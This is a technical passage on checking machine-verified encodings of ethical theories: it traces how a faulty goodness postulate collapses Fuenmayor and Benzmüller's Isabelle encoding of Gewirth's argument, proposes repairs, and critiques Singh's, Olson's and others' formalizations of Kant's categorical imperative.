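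Benzmüller constructed this model by hand and had Isabelle check it. The same approach works for finite models, and the result then doesn't depend on the model finder being correct. Of the 170 statements in his Isabelle files, 125 are theorems that Isabelle has checked, including those about the models he wrote out. The 28 claims that something doesn't follow and the 16 claims of consistency still depend on Nitpick's output. The remaining statement records that no model exists up to a certain size.

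In the logic of agency that has only infinite models, the same problem affects every test that needs a model. Benzmüller and colleagues report that it occurred in a master's thesis on this logic, where searches like those in the data protection example got no response. An author who uses this logic can still prove theorems and look for contradictions, but has to construct any models by hand.

Even with a perfect search, the author would have to decide which statements to test. An encoding might imply any of infinitely many statements, and a countermodel to one needn't be a countermodel to another. Some tests cover many statements at once. If the axioms are consistent, for instance, they never both prove and refute a statement. But no general test can find every unwanted theorem, because which theorems are unwanted depends on what the ethical theory rejects. For example, Benzmüller and Parent's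 tests of Carmo and Jones's logic missed the conditional duty to kill the boss.

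## Finding and repairing a faulty postulate

The proof in the published Gewirth encoding is correct, and its axioms are consistent. But the axioms also imply that whatever could be either true or false ought ideally to be true and ought ideally to be false. The fault lies in Goodness 3, the postulate that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added to get from value to obligation:

$$\Diamond_p\varphi \rightarrow O(\varphi \mid \Box^D\,\text{Good}(a,\varphi))$$

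The postulate's formula is much stronger than the modest principle it was meant to express: if something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is good for somebody in every context.

### From one postulate to a collapse

Take any context, any individual, such as Ann, and any statement $\varphi$ that is true in at least one possible alternative.

1. By Goodness 3, $\varphi$ is obligatory given that it is good for Ann in every context.
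2. Conditions 5a and 5b imply that whatever is obligatory given a condition is compatible with that condition. So there is at least one world where the condition holds.
3. The condition has the same truth value at every world, because $\Box^D$ means "true in every context" whichever world we start from. So it holds at all worlds, and $\varphi$ really is good for Ann in every context.
4. This makes $\varphi$ obligatory given the set of all worlds. By 5e, it is still obligatory when we consider only the possible alternatives, since it is true in at least one of them.
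5. If $\varphi$ is also false in a possible alternative, it is an ideal obligation.

The same steps work for $\neg\varphi$. For example, if Ann could either return Ben's book or keep it, then ideally she ought to return it and ideally she ought to keep it. She violates one of these obligations whatever she does.

Let $F$ mean that Ann has freedom and well-being. By FWB 2 and FWB 3, $F$ could be true and could be false, so $F$ and $\neg F$ are both ideal obligations. "Ought to can" then implies that each ought ideally to be an open possibility. By the interference postulate, nobody ought to interfere with Ann's having freedom and well-being or with her lacking them. She therefore has a right to have them and a right to lack them. No step depends on Ann acting on any purpose, so all individuals have both rights, whether or not they are agents.

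A defender might reply that people should be free to give up their freedom, but another unwanted theorem is harder to accept. Since "nobody interferes with $F$" is an ideal obligation, it is true in some possible alternatives and false in others. So is its negation, "somebody interferes with $F$", and by the collapse that is an ideal obligation too. The encoding therefore implies both that nobody ought to interfere with Ann's freedom and well-being and that somebody ought to.

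### The line that uses it

The published proof takes a shortcut through the faulty postulate. After assuming that the agent `I` acts on a purpose, and deriving that this purpose is good, *Theory GewirthArgument* continues with this line (with the names shortened):

```
hence "∃P. ⌊Good I P ∧ Needs I FWB P⌋D"
  using FWB2 Goodness3 sem_5ab by blast
```

The line claims that there is a single purpose that is good for `I` in every context and for which `I` needs freedom and well-being. `sem_5ab` is the result that an obligation is compatible with its condition. The three facts after `using` therefore allow steps 1 to 3 of the collapse, with freedom and well-being as the possible thing that turns out to be good. The word `hence` also brings in the previous line, that `I` needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.

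The assumption that `I` acts isn't among these facts, and nothing later in the proof uses it. Isabelle still accepts the final conclusion, "if `I` acts, then `I` has a right", because a proved statement remains true when a condition is added to it.

A shorter proof can omit more postulates. Goodness 3 and FWB 2 imply that Ann's freedom and well-being are obligatory, so the proof doesn't have to show first that she needs them. Goodness 3, FWB 2, FWB 3, "ought to can" and the interference postulate are enough to prove the theorem. The other four postulates are unnecessary, including all three that come from Gewirth: that people's purposes are good for them, that what they need for a good purpose is good for them, and that they need freedom and well-being for every purpose.

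This mistake is easy to make with automated provers, which search for any proof of the conclusion, not necessarily the one the theorist had in mind. This may be one of the intermediate steps that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller got from automated tools.

No published work seems to discuss the problem. The encoding's change history lists only the revision of April 2019, and the version built in February 2026 still contains Goodness 3 unchanged. Meanwhile, other work relies on the encoding. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing AI safety on Gewirth's principle and say that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have carried out the formal check Kornai had called for. They want safety to increase as an AI system gets better at reasoning, but with these axioms, better reasoning would only make it easier to derive an obligation to interfere with people's freedom.

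### Why the checks passed

The axioms are consistent because Carmo and Jones's conditions allow a very undemanding kind of obligation. Here is a model with one context, one individual and two worlds, the same size as the one Nitpick found:

- Ann has freedom and well-being in world 1 and lacks them in world 2. The context belongs to world 1.
- Both worlds are possible alternatives to each other and to themselves, but each world's only open alternative is itself.
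- Ann acts on no purpose, everything is good for her, and she needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
- Ann interferes with whatever is false.
- $Y$ is obligatory given $X$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ overlap, meaning that they have a world in common.

The last rule satisfies conditions 5a to 5e. A contradiction overlaps with nothing, and whether $X$ and $Y$ overlap depends only on the worlds in $X$. The other three conditions require an obligation only where there is an overlap. But in this model, "$B$ ought to be the case given $A$" means only that $A$ and $B$ can be true together. The published axioms force this rule on every model in which all worlds are possible alternatives in some context.

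An older version of the logic would have exposed the fault. In Carmo and Jones's 1997 system, obligations to $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ would combine into an obligation to do the impossible, so FWB 2 and FWB 3 would have made the axioms inconsistent. Kjos-Hanssen recounts that Carmo and Jones adopted the weaker form of 5c after he criticised the logic in 1996. In this case, the logic's tolerance of inconsistent information, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present as an advantage, hid a mistake.

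Repeating the published tests for collapse with all the postulates in place wouldn't have helped. They ask whether everything true is obligatory, and statements that couldn't be false are always exceptions, because an ideal obligation has to be one that somebody could violate. A better test leaves those statements out:

$$(\Diamond_p\varphi \wedge \Diamond_p\neg\varphi) \rightarrow O_i\varphi$$

This should have countermodels, but with the published axioms it is a theorem.

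Another useful test is to ask for a model in which something is still undecided. The published axioms have no finite model of this kind:

1. Let $u$ be any possible alternative. "The world is not $u$" could be true or false, so it is an ideal obligation.
2. By "ought to can", it ought ideally to be an open possibility that the world is not $u$. As with any ideal obligation, this must be false in some possible alternative $v$. At $v$, the only open alternative is $u$.
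3. Each $u$ requires a different $v$. If there are finitely many possible alternatives, this uses up all of them, so each has exactly one open alternative.

In every model Nitpick could find, nobody in any context has a choice about anything, which is a strange result for a theory of agency.

### Repairing the goodness postulate

In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation implies that its condition is possible, and *Theory CJDDLplus* includes this as a lemma. In everyday English, "given that it is good for Ann, it ought to happen" doesn't imply that it is or could be good for her. The logic's extra implication is usually harmless. For example, "given that Ann has made a promise, she ought to keep it" implies only that she makes a promise in some world. But if a condition containing $\Box^D$ holds in some world, it holds in all of them.

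The collapse comes from $\Box^D$, although Fuenmayor and Benzmüller included it to keep the postulate weak and wrote that the postulate would be "much stronger" without it. Without $\Box^D$, the postulate would imply that whatever is possible is good for Ann in at least one world where it is true. That is still an odd assumption, but it doesn't make everything obligatory.

The simplest repair is to require $\varphi$ to be good before anything follows about obligation:

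$$(\Diamond_p\varphi \wedge \Box^D\,\text{Good}(a,\varphi)) \rightarrow O(\varphi \mid \Box^D\,\text{Good}(a,\varphi))$$

The condition after the bar is now redundant, since it holds at every world whenever the first part of the formula is true. Keeping it leaves the later lines of the published proof almost unchanged.

The faulty line must be removed, and the argument Gewirth intended can replace it. If Ann acts in the chosen context, then essential agency, Goodness 1, FWB 1 and Goodness 2 imply that freedom and well-being are good for her in every context. The line that derives a conditional obligation from Goodness 3 and FWB 2 must now also cite this result, because the repaired postulate requires it. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

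All of the postulates that previously had no effect now have one. The table compares the model of the published axioms with two models of the repaired ones. All three models have the same two worlds and the same alternatives, and in each of them Ann interferes with whatever is false. Nothing is obligatory given an empty set of worlds.

| | Published axioms | Repaired axioms, Ann acts | Repaired axioms, Ann does not act |
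|---|---|---|---|
| What is good for Ann | everything | having freedom and well-being | nothing |
| $Y$ is obligatory given $X$ if … | $Y$ is true in at least one world of $X$ | $Y$ is true in world 1, or in world 2 if $X$ contains only world 2 | $Y$ is true in every world of $X$ |
| Right to freedom and well-being | yes | yes | no |
| Right to lack them | yes | no | no |

In the middle column, Ann acts on the purpose of having freedom and well-being and has no right to lack them, which makes this a countermodel to the unwanted theorem. The last column is a countermodel to the claim that everybody has the right whether or not they act, so the proof now needs the premise that Ann is an agent.

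The repaired postulate still has some unwanted consequences. Suppose that Ann acts on the purpose of ruining Ben in every context. His ruin is then good for her a priori, and if it is possible, it ought to happen. The $\Box^D$ doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only purposes that she lacks in some contexts. Someone encoding the theory could avoid the problem by also requiring that Ann need $\varphi$ for every purpose. Freedom and well-being meet this requirement by FWB 1, so the proof would still work, and it would be closer to Gewirth's argument, which is about what agents need in order to act at all.

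### Repairing the interference postulate

The interference postulate consists of two claims:

- If somebody interferes with something, it is not an open possibility.
- If something is not an open possibility, somebody interferes with it.

The first is reasonable if "interferes" means "successfully interferes", as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller intend. The second implies that somebody is interfering even when something is impossible for natural reasons. If a landslide trapped Ben, somebody would be interfering with his walk. Ann can never be taller than herself, so somebody would always be interfering with that too. And if Ann were dying of an incurable disease, somebody would be violating her right to well-being, even if everyone around her were trying to save her.

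The proof needs only the first claim, as long as we also postulate that interference with anybody's freedom and well-being is possible:

$$\forall a\,\Diamond_p\,\exists b\,\text{Int}(b,\text{FWB}(a))$$

The last part of the proof then runs as follows:

1. By "ought to can", it ought ideally to be an open possibility that Ann has freedom and well-being.
2. In every world where this is an open possibility, nobody interferes with it.
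3. In this logic, whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory. So it is obligatory, among the possible alternatives, that nobody interferes.
4. By the new postulate, somebody does interfere in at least one possible alternative. "Nobody interferes" is therefore something people could violate, which makes it an ideal obligation, and Ann has her right.

In the published version, the second claim made the new postulate unnecessary. An ideal obligation that $F$ be open implies that $F$ is closed off in some possible alternative, and it followed from this and the second claim that somebody interferes.

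Three worlds show the difference. In world 1, Ann has freedom and well-being. In world 2, Ben has locked her up. In world 3, a landslide has trapped her and nobody is interfering. Suppose all three are possible alternatives, each world's only open alternative is itself, and something is obligatory among the three if it is true in world 1. Ann then has a right to freedom and well-being in every world, but it is violated only in world 2.

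The encoder could go further and drop "ought to can", the premise that seemed doubtful for defence lawyers. Suppose we replace the first claim with the postulate that interference is successful, meaning that whatever somebody interferes with is false. Then nobody interferes with Ann's freedom and well-being in any world where she has them, so step 3 follows directly from the obligation that she have them. FWB 3 also becomes unnecessary, because if interference with her freedom and well-being is possible, she could lack them.

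The one-way postulate depends more on the principle that whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory, which also leads to Ross's paradox. This principle doesn't hold in one of Kjos-Hanssen's suggested revisions of the logic, where essentially one thing is obligatory in each context, so the one-way postulate wouldn't be enough there.

### What the repaired proof still assumes

Neither repair removes the fault that Kjos-Hanssen found in Carmo and Jones's logic, in which violating the duty to return Ben's book implied a duty to burn it. In the three-world example, it is obligatory that Ann have freedom and well-being. Given that she lacks them, it is obligatory that Ben has locked her up, and also obligatory that a landslide has trapped her. The two-world models can't show this fault because they have only one world in which she lacks freedom and well-being.

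The repaired encoding also gives terrible advice when two agents, Ann and Ben, are in a desert with only enough water to keep one of them alive. Either of them could drink it, or somebody could pour it into the sand.

1. Ideally, Ann ought to have freedom and well-being, and so ought Ben. Each is still possible, so both are actual obligations, but they can no longer both be fulfilled.
2. Obligations spread, so it ought to be that Ann survives or somebody pours the water away. It also ought to be that Ben survives or somebody pours the water away.
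3. Pouring it away fulfils both of these obligations, so they are compatible. By 5c, somebody ought to pour the water away.

This is the same problem as James's duty to marry Deirdre. Kjos-Hanssen's repaired logic is better, because it uses a function to pick out the ideal worlds in each context. Suppose the function ranks worlds where both Ann and Ben survive above worlds where only one does, and those above worlds where neither does. Ann and Ben then each have an ideal right to freedom and well-being. In the desert, where the best remaining worlds have one survivor, it is obligatory that one of them drinks the water. The repaired proof works in this logic if at least one ideal world is among the possible alternatives, because Kjos-Hanssen's rule is to relax the standards "only when absolutely necessary".

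Some of the remaining assumptions are about ethics, not logic. One is essential agency, which the published proof did not use but the repaired proof does. It requires Ann to be an agent even in a context in whose world she is in a permanent coma. An encoder could avoid this assumption by restricting the postulate to people who are agents in the current context, and by having it test only whether something is good for them in every context where they are agents.

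The step from value to obligation is harder to avoid. The repaired postulate still implies that if freedom and well-being are good for Ann in every context, it simply ought to be the case that she has them, and that this is as true from Ben's standpoint as from hers. Critics who think Ann can need the water without Ben having any duty to leave it for her will reject this premise, as they rejected the original argument. The repair doesn't resolve their objection, but it makes the objection relevant to the proof. In the published version, the theorem would have followed even if a critic denied everything Gewirth explicitly assumed.

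Fuenmayor and Benzmüller aimed to show that a complicated ethical theory could be written in a readable form that a computer can check, rather than to defend Gewirth. They succeeded, and they also identified places where Gewirth's argument needed extra premises. They consider an encoding adequate if it validates the right candidate theorems and invalidates the wrong ones. Their published axioms fail that standard, but adding one clause to Goodness 3 removes the general collapse and leaves most of their proof intact.

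## Comparing rival encodings: Kant's categorical imperative

Several authors have encoded Kant's categorical imperative, so their encodings can be compared on the same cases. The proofs are also worth comparing, because two encodings can both imply that a false promise is wrong without either doing so for Kant's reason.

### The universal law and three kinds of contradiction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant held that all rational agents must follow the categorical imperative, whatever they happen to want. He stated it in several ways, and encoders have concentrated on two:

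- The formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law.
- The formula of humanity: never treat anyone, including yourself, merely as a means, but always also as an end.

A maxim is the principle that people understand themselves to be acting on. Ann's maxim might be "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." To apply the formula of universal law, she imagines a world in which everybody acts on this maxim and asks whether willing that world involves a contradiction. Olson explains that this differs from asking whether she would like everybody to act that way, which would be a version of the Golden Rule.

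Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here.

| Reading | A maxim fails if, when everybody acts on it, … | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | the act becomes impossible. | If everybody made false promises, the practice of promising would disappear, so nobody could make one. |
| Teleological | the result conflicts with a purpose that rational agents have by nature. | Universal murder conflicts with the natural purpose of happiness. |
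| Practical | the act no longer achieves the agent's purpose. | Nobody would believe Ann's promise, so she wouldn't get the money. |

The logical reading has trouble ruling out violence, because killing would still be possible if every mother killed her crying children to get some sleep. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the practical reading, which does rule out this killing. A mother who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and in the imagined world her own mother might have killed her as a baby. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, and Olson both adopt the practical reading, so they are trying to encode the same version of the same formula.

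### Kroy and Powers

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of the first two formulas in 1976. In Singh's summary, its central principle is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. The principle rules out making an exception for oneself, but it would still be true if everyone were permitted to lie.

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three views of how the categorical imperative works:

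- **Mere consistency:** the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts.
- **Commonsense practical reasoning:** the machine uses rules with exceptions, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.
- **Coherency:** the machine checks a new maxim against those it already has, much as people revise their beliefs.

Each view has a difficulty. A bare consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Common sense requires rules that tolerate exceptions, since the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) remarks that it is unclear how a machine would update its maxims. Powers didn't provide a detailed formal system, so the first fully worked-out encoding discussed here is of the other formula.

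### Lindner and Bentzen on treating people as means

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, use causal models, like those that Beckers and colleagues use to define harm. A model lists the available acts, their consequences, the goals of each act, and whether each act or consequence affects a person positively or negatively. It also includes equations for what causes what. Lindner and Bentzen then define three terms:

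- An act treats somebody as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- On their narrower reading, an act treats somebody as a means if it affects them through something that helps to bring about a goal.
- On their wider reading, an act treats somebody as a means if the act itself or any direct consequence of it affects them.

An act is permissible if it treats no one as a means without also treating them as an end. The narrower and wider readings of "treating someone as a means" differ about the trolley problem, in which somebody can save five people by diverting a tram towards one. The narrower reading permits the diversion because the one person's death isn't what saves the five, while the wider reading forbids it.

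The definition also forbids some harmless acts. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Everybody benefits, but Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals, so under the definition he treats her merely as a means. If he adds her happiness to his goals, the act becomes permissible. Likewise, taking a taxi is permissible only if the passenger's goals include the driver's earnings.

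The verdict depends heavily on how the modeller describes a case. The definition permits Bob to have his leg amputated so that he survives, because survival is good for him. It forbids suicide because the only goal in the model is death, which Lindner and Bentzen don't count as a benefit to him. But they also describe Bob as wanting relief from pain. If the model listed that relief as his goal and counted it as good for him, the definition would permit suicide for the same reason it permits amputation.

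When Bob leaves Alice to drown, he isn't using her, so the definition permits it. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add the principle that one must choose, among the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. This requires Bob to rescue her. But they found no satisfactory treatment of Kant's example of somebody who neglects a talent. Whether Bob becomes an artist or enjoys a lazy life, his goal benefits only himself, so the extra principle doesn't favor either option. They could add an audience that would enjoy his art, but the encoding would then require him to develop his talent because it benefits others, whereas Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself.

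Lindner and Bentzen write that they aren't trying to find the correct interpretation of Kant. Singh is more ambitious and describes the goal as an implementation faithful to the philosophical literature.

### Singh's definitions

Singh adds about 100 lines of Isabelle code to Benzmüller and colleagues' embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Singh divides a maxim $M$ into three parts: the circumstances $C$, the act $A$ and the goal $G$. In Ann's maxim, $C$ is being short of cash, $A$ is making a false promise and $G$ is getting easy money. The act takes a person as its argument, so $A(s)$ means that $s$ performs it.

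| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ wills $M$ | $C \rightarrow A(s)$ | If the circumstances hold, $s$ performs the act. |
| $M$ is effective for $s$ | $s$ wills $M$ $\leftrightarrow G$ | The goal is achieved if and only if $s$ wills the maxim. |
| $M$ is not universalizable for $s$ | At every world, if everybody wills $M$, then $M$ is not effective for $s$. | The maxim fails wherever everybody adopts it. |
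| $M$ is well-formed for $s$ | At every world, $\neg(C \rightarrow G) \wedge \neg(C \rightarrow A(s))$ | The circumstances don't contain the goal or the act. |

The formula of universal law becomes the axiom that if a maxim is well-formed and not universalizable for a person, it is prohibited for that person.

These definitions simplify Kant in two ways. First, the definition of willing leaves out the goal, so two people who visit a sick friend, one out of kindness and the other in hope of an inheritance, count as willing each other's maxims. Second, the goal, unlike the act, doesn't take a person as an argument. When everybody adopts Ann's maxim, they all make false promises, but $G$ remains a single statement rather than a separate one about each person's own money.

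Singh added the well-formedness condition after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent without it. Suppose the circumstances guarantee the act but the goal is never achieved. Then everybody wills the maxim, it is never effective, and the axiom prohibits something unavoidable, which Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't allow. Singh's example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast."

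### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh tests the encoding on two disputes about Kant. One is whether his ban on lying also covers jokes. Korsgaard thinks it doesn't, because a lie works only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who don't. Singh therefore defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. A joke is a maxim with the same kind of act but a goal that doesn't require belief. Singh also assumes a convention of trust, under which nobody believes a particular falsehood if everybody utters it. Isabelle verifies proofs that lies are prohibited and that jokes are permissible.

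The other dispute concerns a murderer, Bill, who comes to your door looking for Sara. She is inside, and you could protect her by saying she is out. Critics object that Kant's test forbids this lie, because murderers wouldn't believe it if everybody lied to them. Korsgaard replies that Bill has to hide his plan and will assume that you don't know about it, so your lie would work even if everybody lied to people like him. If Bill announces his plan, Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer. Isabelle accepts a proof that the lie is permissible when he hides it.

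Singh then runs eight tests on this encoding, on Kroy's principle, and on Carmo and Jones's logic with nothing added.

| Test | Logic alone | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law isn't already a theorem of the logic. | fail | pass | pass |
| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everybody. | fail | pass | pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other. | fail | fail | pass |
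| "A and B ought to be so" is equivalent to "A ought to be so and B ought to be so". | fail | fail | pass |
| Acts that not everybody could perform are prohibited. | fail | fail | pass |
| The encoding evaluates maxims, not just acts. | fail | fail | pass |
| The encoding can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising. | fail | fail | pass |
| The encoding can prohibit natural acts, such as killing. | fail | fail | pass |

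A common set of tests is useful because it lets readers compare encodings built from different definitions. But these tests mostly check whether an encoding can prove something, and none checks whether it prohibits an innocent maxim.

### Every well-formed maxim is prohibited

The definition of well-formedness is much stronger than its explanation in words. In this logic, "if $C$, then $G$" is false only when $C$ is true and $G$ is false, which has drastic consequences:

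1. A well-formed maxim has true circumstances and an unachieved goal at every world, and $s$ performs the act at no world.
2. So $s$ doesn't will the maxim at any world.
3. So there is no world where everybody wills it.
4. "Not universalizable" is a claim about all the worlds where everybody wills the maxim. There are none, so the claim is trivially true.
5. The axiom therefore prohibits the maxim.

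These steps don't depend on what the act is, so they work equally well for "When I am short of cash, I will work an extra shift to get some money." But they apply only if there is no possible world in which Ann works an extra shift. If she does so in even one, the maxim isn't well-formed, and the axiom implies nothing about it. The same is true of false promises, so the axiom prohibits only acts that the person does in no possible world.

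The fault affects the Isabelle system as well as the printed definitions. The theorem about lying has five assumptions:

1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. It is well-formed.
3. It is a lie.
4. The convention of trust holds.
5. The circumstances hold at every world.

Singh's printed proof cites only assumptions 1, 2 and 5, and does not use the two assumptions that contain Korsgaard's argument. Isabelle would therefore accept the same proof for the extra shift, or for any other well-formed maxim.

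The theorem about jokes has the opposite problem. Its proof assumes that the maxim is well-formed and is a joke, but doesn't use the universal law. The universal law prohibits every well-formed maxim, so if "permissible" means "not prohibited", no maxim can satisfy the theorem's assumptions and the theorem is vacuous. The likely reason is that the goal of a well-formed maxim is false at every world. This makes "if the goal is achieved, somebody believes the falsehood" true at every world, so the goal counts as requiring belief, and no well-formed maxim can be a joke.

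The proof about the murderer uses two facts, that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. Singh explains in a code comment that the common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition, so the proof doesn't use them. But your maxim is also well-formed by assumption, so the axiom prohibits it. Here too, the assumptions can't all be true if "permissible" means "not prohibited".

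The eight tests don't detect any of this. The encoding can prohibit both conventional and natural acts because it prohibits every well-formed maxim. It is harder to explain why the encoding passes the test for contradictory obligations. Suppose "prohibited" means that refraining is obligatory in the circumstances, and that anything is obligatory in a context if it is true at some world in that context. Suppose also that there are two worlds, one in which Ann returns Ben's book and one in which she keeps it. The printed axiom holds in this model, since the people concerned refrain from the prohibited acts at every world. But Ann ought to return the book and ought not to return it. The encoding may pass because the test is limited to well-formed maxims, since Ann can't both never return the book and never fail to return it.

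### Repairing Singh's encoding

The obvious repair is to move the negation. Instead of requiring that the circumstances fail to bring the act and goal with them at *every* world, the encoder can require this at *some* world. Suppose Ann is short of cash in each of these worlds:

- **World 1:** Nobody makes a false promise, and Ann gets no money.
- **World 2:** Only Ann makes a false promise, and she gets the money.
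- **World 3:** Everybody makes false promises, so nobody believes Ann and she gets no money.

Ann's maxim is now well-formed. Everybody wills it only in world 3, where it isn't effective, so the axiom prohibits it. If the act were working an extra shift, Ann would be paid in world 3 too, and the axiom wouldn't prohibit it. The convention of trust now matters, because without it there could be a world in which everybody lies and Ann still gets the money.

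This repair causes a new problem if "prohibited" means only that people ought not to perform the act in those circumstances. Suppose Ann's maxim is "When it's cold, I will wear a coat in order to be taller than myself." Nobody ever achieves this goal, so the maxim isn't universalizable, and the axiom forbids her to wear a coat when it's cold. A maxim of not wearing a coat for the same goal fails too, so the axiom also forbids her to go without one. By choosing a suitable act, the encoder can derive that whatever is possible in the circumstances is obligatory, which is the collapse that Goodness 3 caused in the Gewirth encoding. To avoid this, the axiom must prohibit doing something for a particular goal, rather than doing it at all.

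### Olson's rules

Olson's logic of April 2026 has operators that work this way. $\text{For}(\varphi, \psi)$ represents the maxim of doing $\varphi$ in order to achieve $\psi$, and "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply only to maxims. The logic has six rules besides those of first-order logic:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| R1 | If doing something causes a result, then whenever somebody does it, the result is true. |
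| R2 | If people will something, they don't also will its opposite. |
| R3 | If $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, then anybody who wills $\varphi$ wills $\psi$. |
| R4 | Willing anything has necessary conditions, such as being alive. |
| R5 | People who act on a maxim perform its act and will its purpose. |
| R6 | If somebody acts on a maxim, its act causes its purpose. |

In Olson's encoding, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. By default, a maxim is impermissible if it can't be proved permissible in the logic. These conditions can be hard to apply because no procedure can establish in every case that a set of first-order formulas is consistent.

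In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and is considering a false promise to her friend Jan. The universal law can't be that everybody makes false promises to Jan, so Olson gives a mechanical rule for replacing names with variables:

1. Replace the agent's name, and any other name in the purpose, with variables that range over *everybody* or *everything* of the right kind.
2. Replace names that occur only in the act with variables meaning *somebody* or *something*.
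3. State that whoever wills the purpose performs the act.

For Karli, this gives:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Wills}(x, \text{Money}(x)) \rightarrow \exists y\,\text{Does}(x, \text{falsePromise}(y))\big)$$

In this encoding, everybody who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The purpose belongs to each person separately, unlike in Singh's encoding.

### The false promise, step by step

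Olson needs three background facts for this case:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** Promising to repay somebody gets a person travel money only if the recipient believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, this law implies that somebody makes a false promise, so by R3 she wills that too.
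2. By B3 and R3, she wills that nobody believes promises.
3. By B2 and R3, she wills that her false promise is not a way of getting travel money.
4. Karli also wills her own maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise *is* a way of getting travel money.
5. R2 rules out willing both, so her maxim is impermissible.

Step 3 has a small gap because B2 is about promises, while the conclusion is about false promises. Olson's notation has separate symbols for the two, and facts about one don't automatically apply to the other. Stating B2 for false promises as well closes the gap.

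A more serious fault is that the contradiction doesn't depend on the universal law. By R5, acting on the maxim means that Karli makes a false promise. By B3, nobody then believes promises, and by B2, hers won't get her any money. But by R6, the promise must get her the money if she is acting on the maxim. The maxim is therefore contradictory even if nobody else adopts it, and B1 is unnecessary too.

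The cause is B3, which implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. But in Kant's example, Karli's promise can work only because most other people keep theirs. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional violations and suggests adding quantifiers for "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most were false, Karli's promise could succeed on its own, and the contradiction would arise only with the universal law. B1 would also have to be stronger, since one other person wanting travel money wouldn't be enough.

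### Murder and never helping

Olson's other two cases follow the same pattern.

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Murder the other job candidate, to be hired and keep the job securely | Murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer. Somebody else wants to be hired over Karli for the same job. | The murder both is and isn't a way of getting the job securely. |
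| Never help anybody, to have time for leisure | Everybody wants leisure. Nobody can stay alive without somebody's help. | Karli wills both that she is alive and that she isn't. |

In both cases, the universal law implies something that Karli's own act doesn't. Her murder of Jan doesn't imply that anybody murders her, and her refusal to help doesn't leave her without help.

Olson uses the difference between the contradictions to distinguish two of Kant's types of duty. In the false promising and murder cases, the means no longer achieves the purpose, which gives a perfect duty never to do such a thing for that purpose. In the helping case, Karli undermines something she needs in order to will anything at all, which gives her an imperfect duty to help people sometimes and to some extent. Singh's encoding doesn't make this distinction.

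The derived obligation is odd, though. Olson defines a maxim as obligatory if it would be impermissible to do the opposite for the same purpose, so Karli has an obligation to help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Kant didn't think that was the reason to help. A definition closer to his view would make helping obligatory if every maxim of never helping anybody is impermissible, whatever its purpose.

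### Willing what isn't true yet

A more general fault of R3 is that nobody can consistently will anything that the background facts rule out. In ordinary modal logics, a rule like R3 applies only when logic alone guarantees that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$. Olson also applies it to implications that hold because of background facts such as B1. If those facts rule out $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ implies every statement, including $\neg\varphi$. Anybody who wills $\varphi$ therefore also wills $\neg\varphi$, which R2 forbids.

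Suppose the facts include the statement that Karli doesn't have travel money, which is presumably why she wants some. Consider the maxim of earning it honestly:

1. By R5, R6 and R1, acting on this maxim implies that she has travel money. By R3, willing the maxim therefore involves willing that she has it.
2. She doesn't have it, so by R3 she also wills that she doesn't.
3. This contradicts R2, so earning the money is impermissible.

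The same argument applies to *not* working as a way of getting the money, so working for it is also obligatory. Olson argues that a surgeon may cut into a willing patient to save her life, because this would still work if every surgeon did it. But if the facts include the statement that nobody has saved the patient yet, the operation becomes impermissible.

The three published examples avoid this problem because their background facts leave out whether Karli has already achieved her purpose. One could fix it by separating general laws, such as how people respond to broken promises, from facts that an act could change. R3 would then apply only to implications that follow from the laws, and facts such as B1 would become explicit assumptions about the imagined world.

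### Circumstances and the tailoring objection

Singh's maxims include circumstances, while Olson's don't. The disagreement is about the tailoring objection, which is that people can make almost any maxim pass the test by describing it narrowly enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everybody adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie, and most people would still believe each other. Singh replies that a person's name isn't morally relevant, but accepts that the encoding doesn't define relevance and leaves the problem for future work.

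Olson agrees that context matters but leaves circumstances out for now because of this objection. That stops people from tailoring the circumstances, but they can still tailor the purpose. The proof in the murder case requires a rival who wants to be hired over Karli for the same job. If she describes her purpose so narrowly that nobody else shares it, the universal law no longer implies that anybody murders her. Olson defends the assumption that a rival exists by saying that Karli can never be certain that there isn't one. That uncertainty is a good reason for her to be careful, but the proof requires that a rival actually exists. People can also tailor the act, as in Olson's example of describing murder as destroying a collection of cells.

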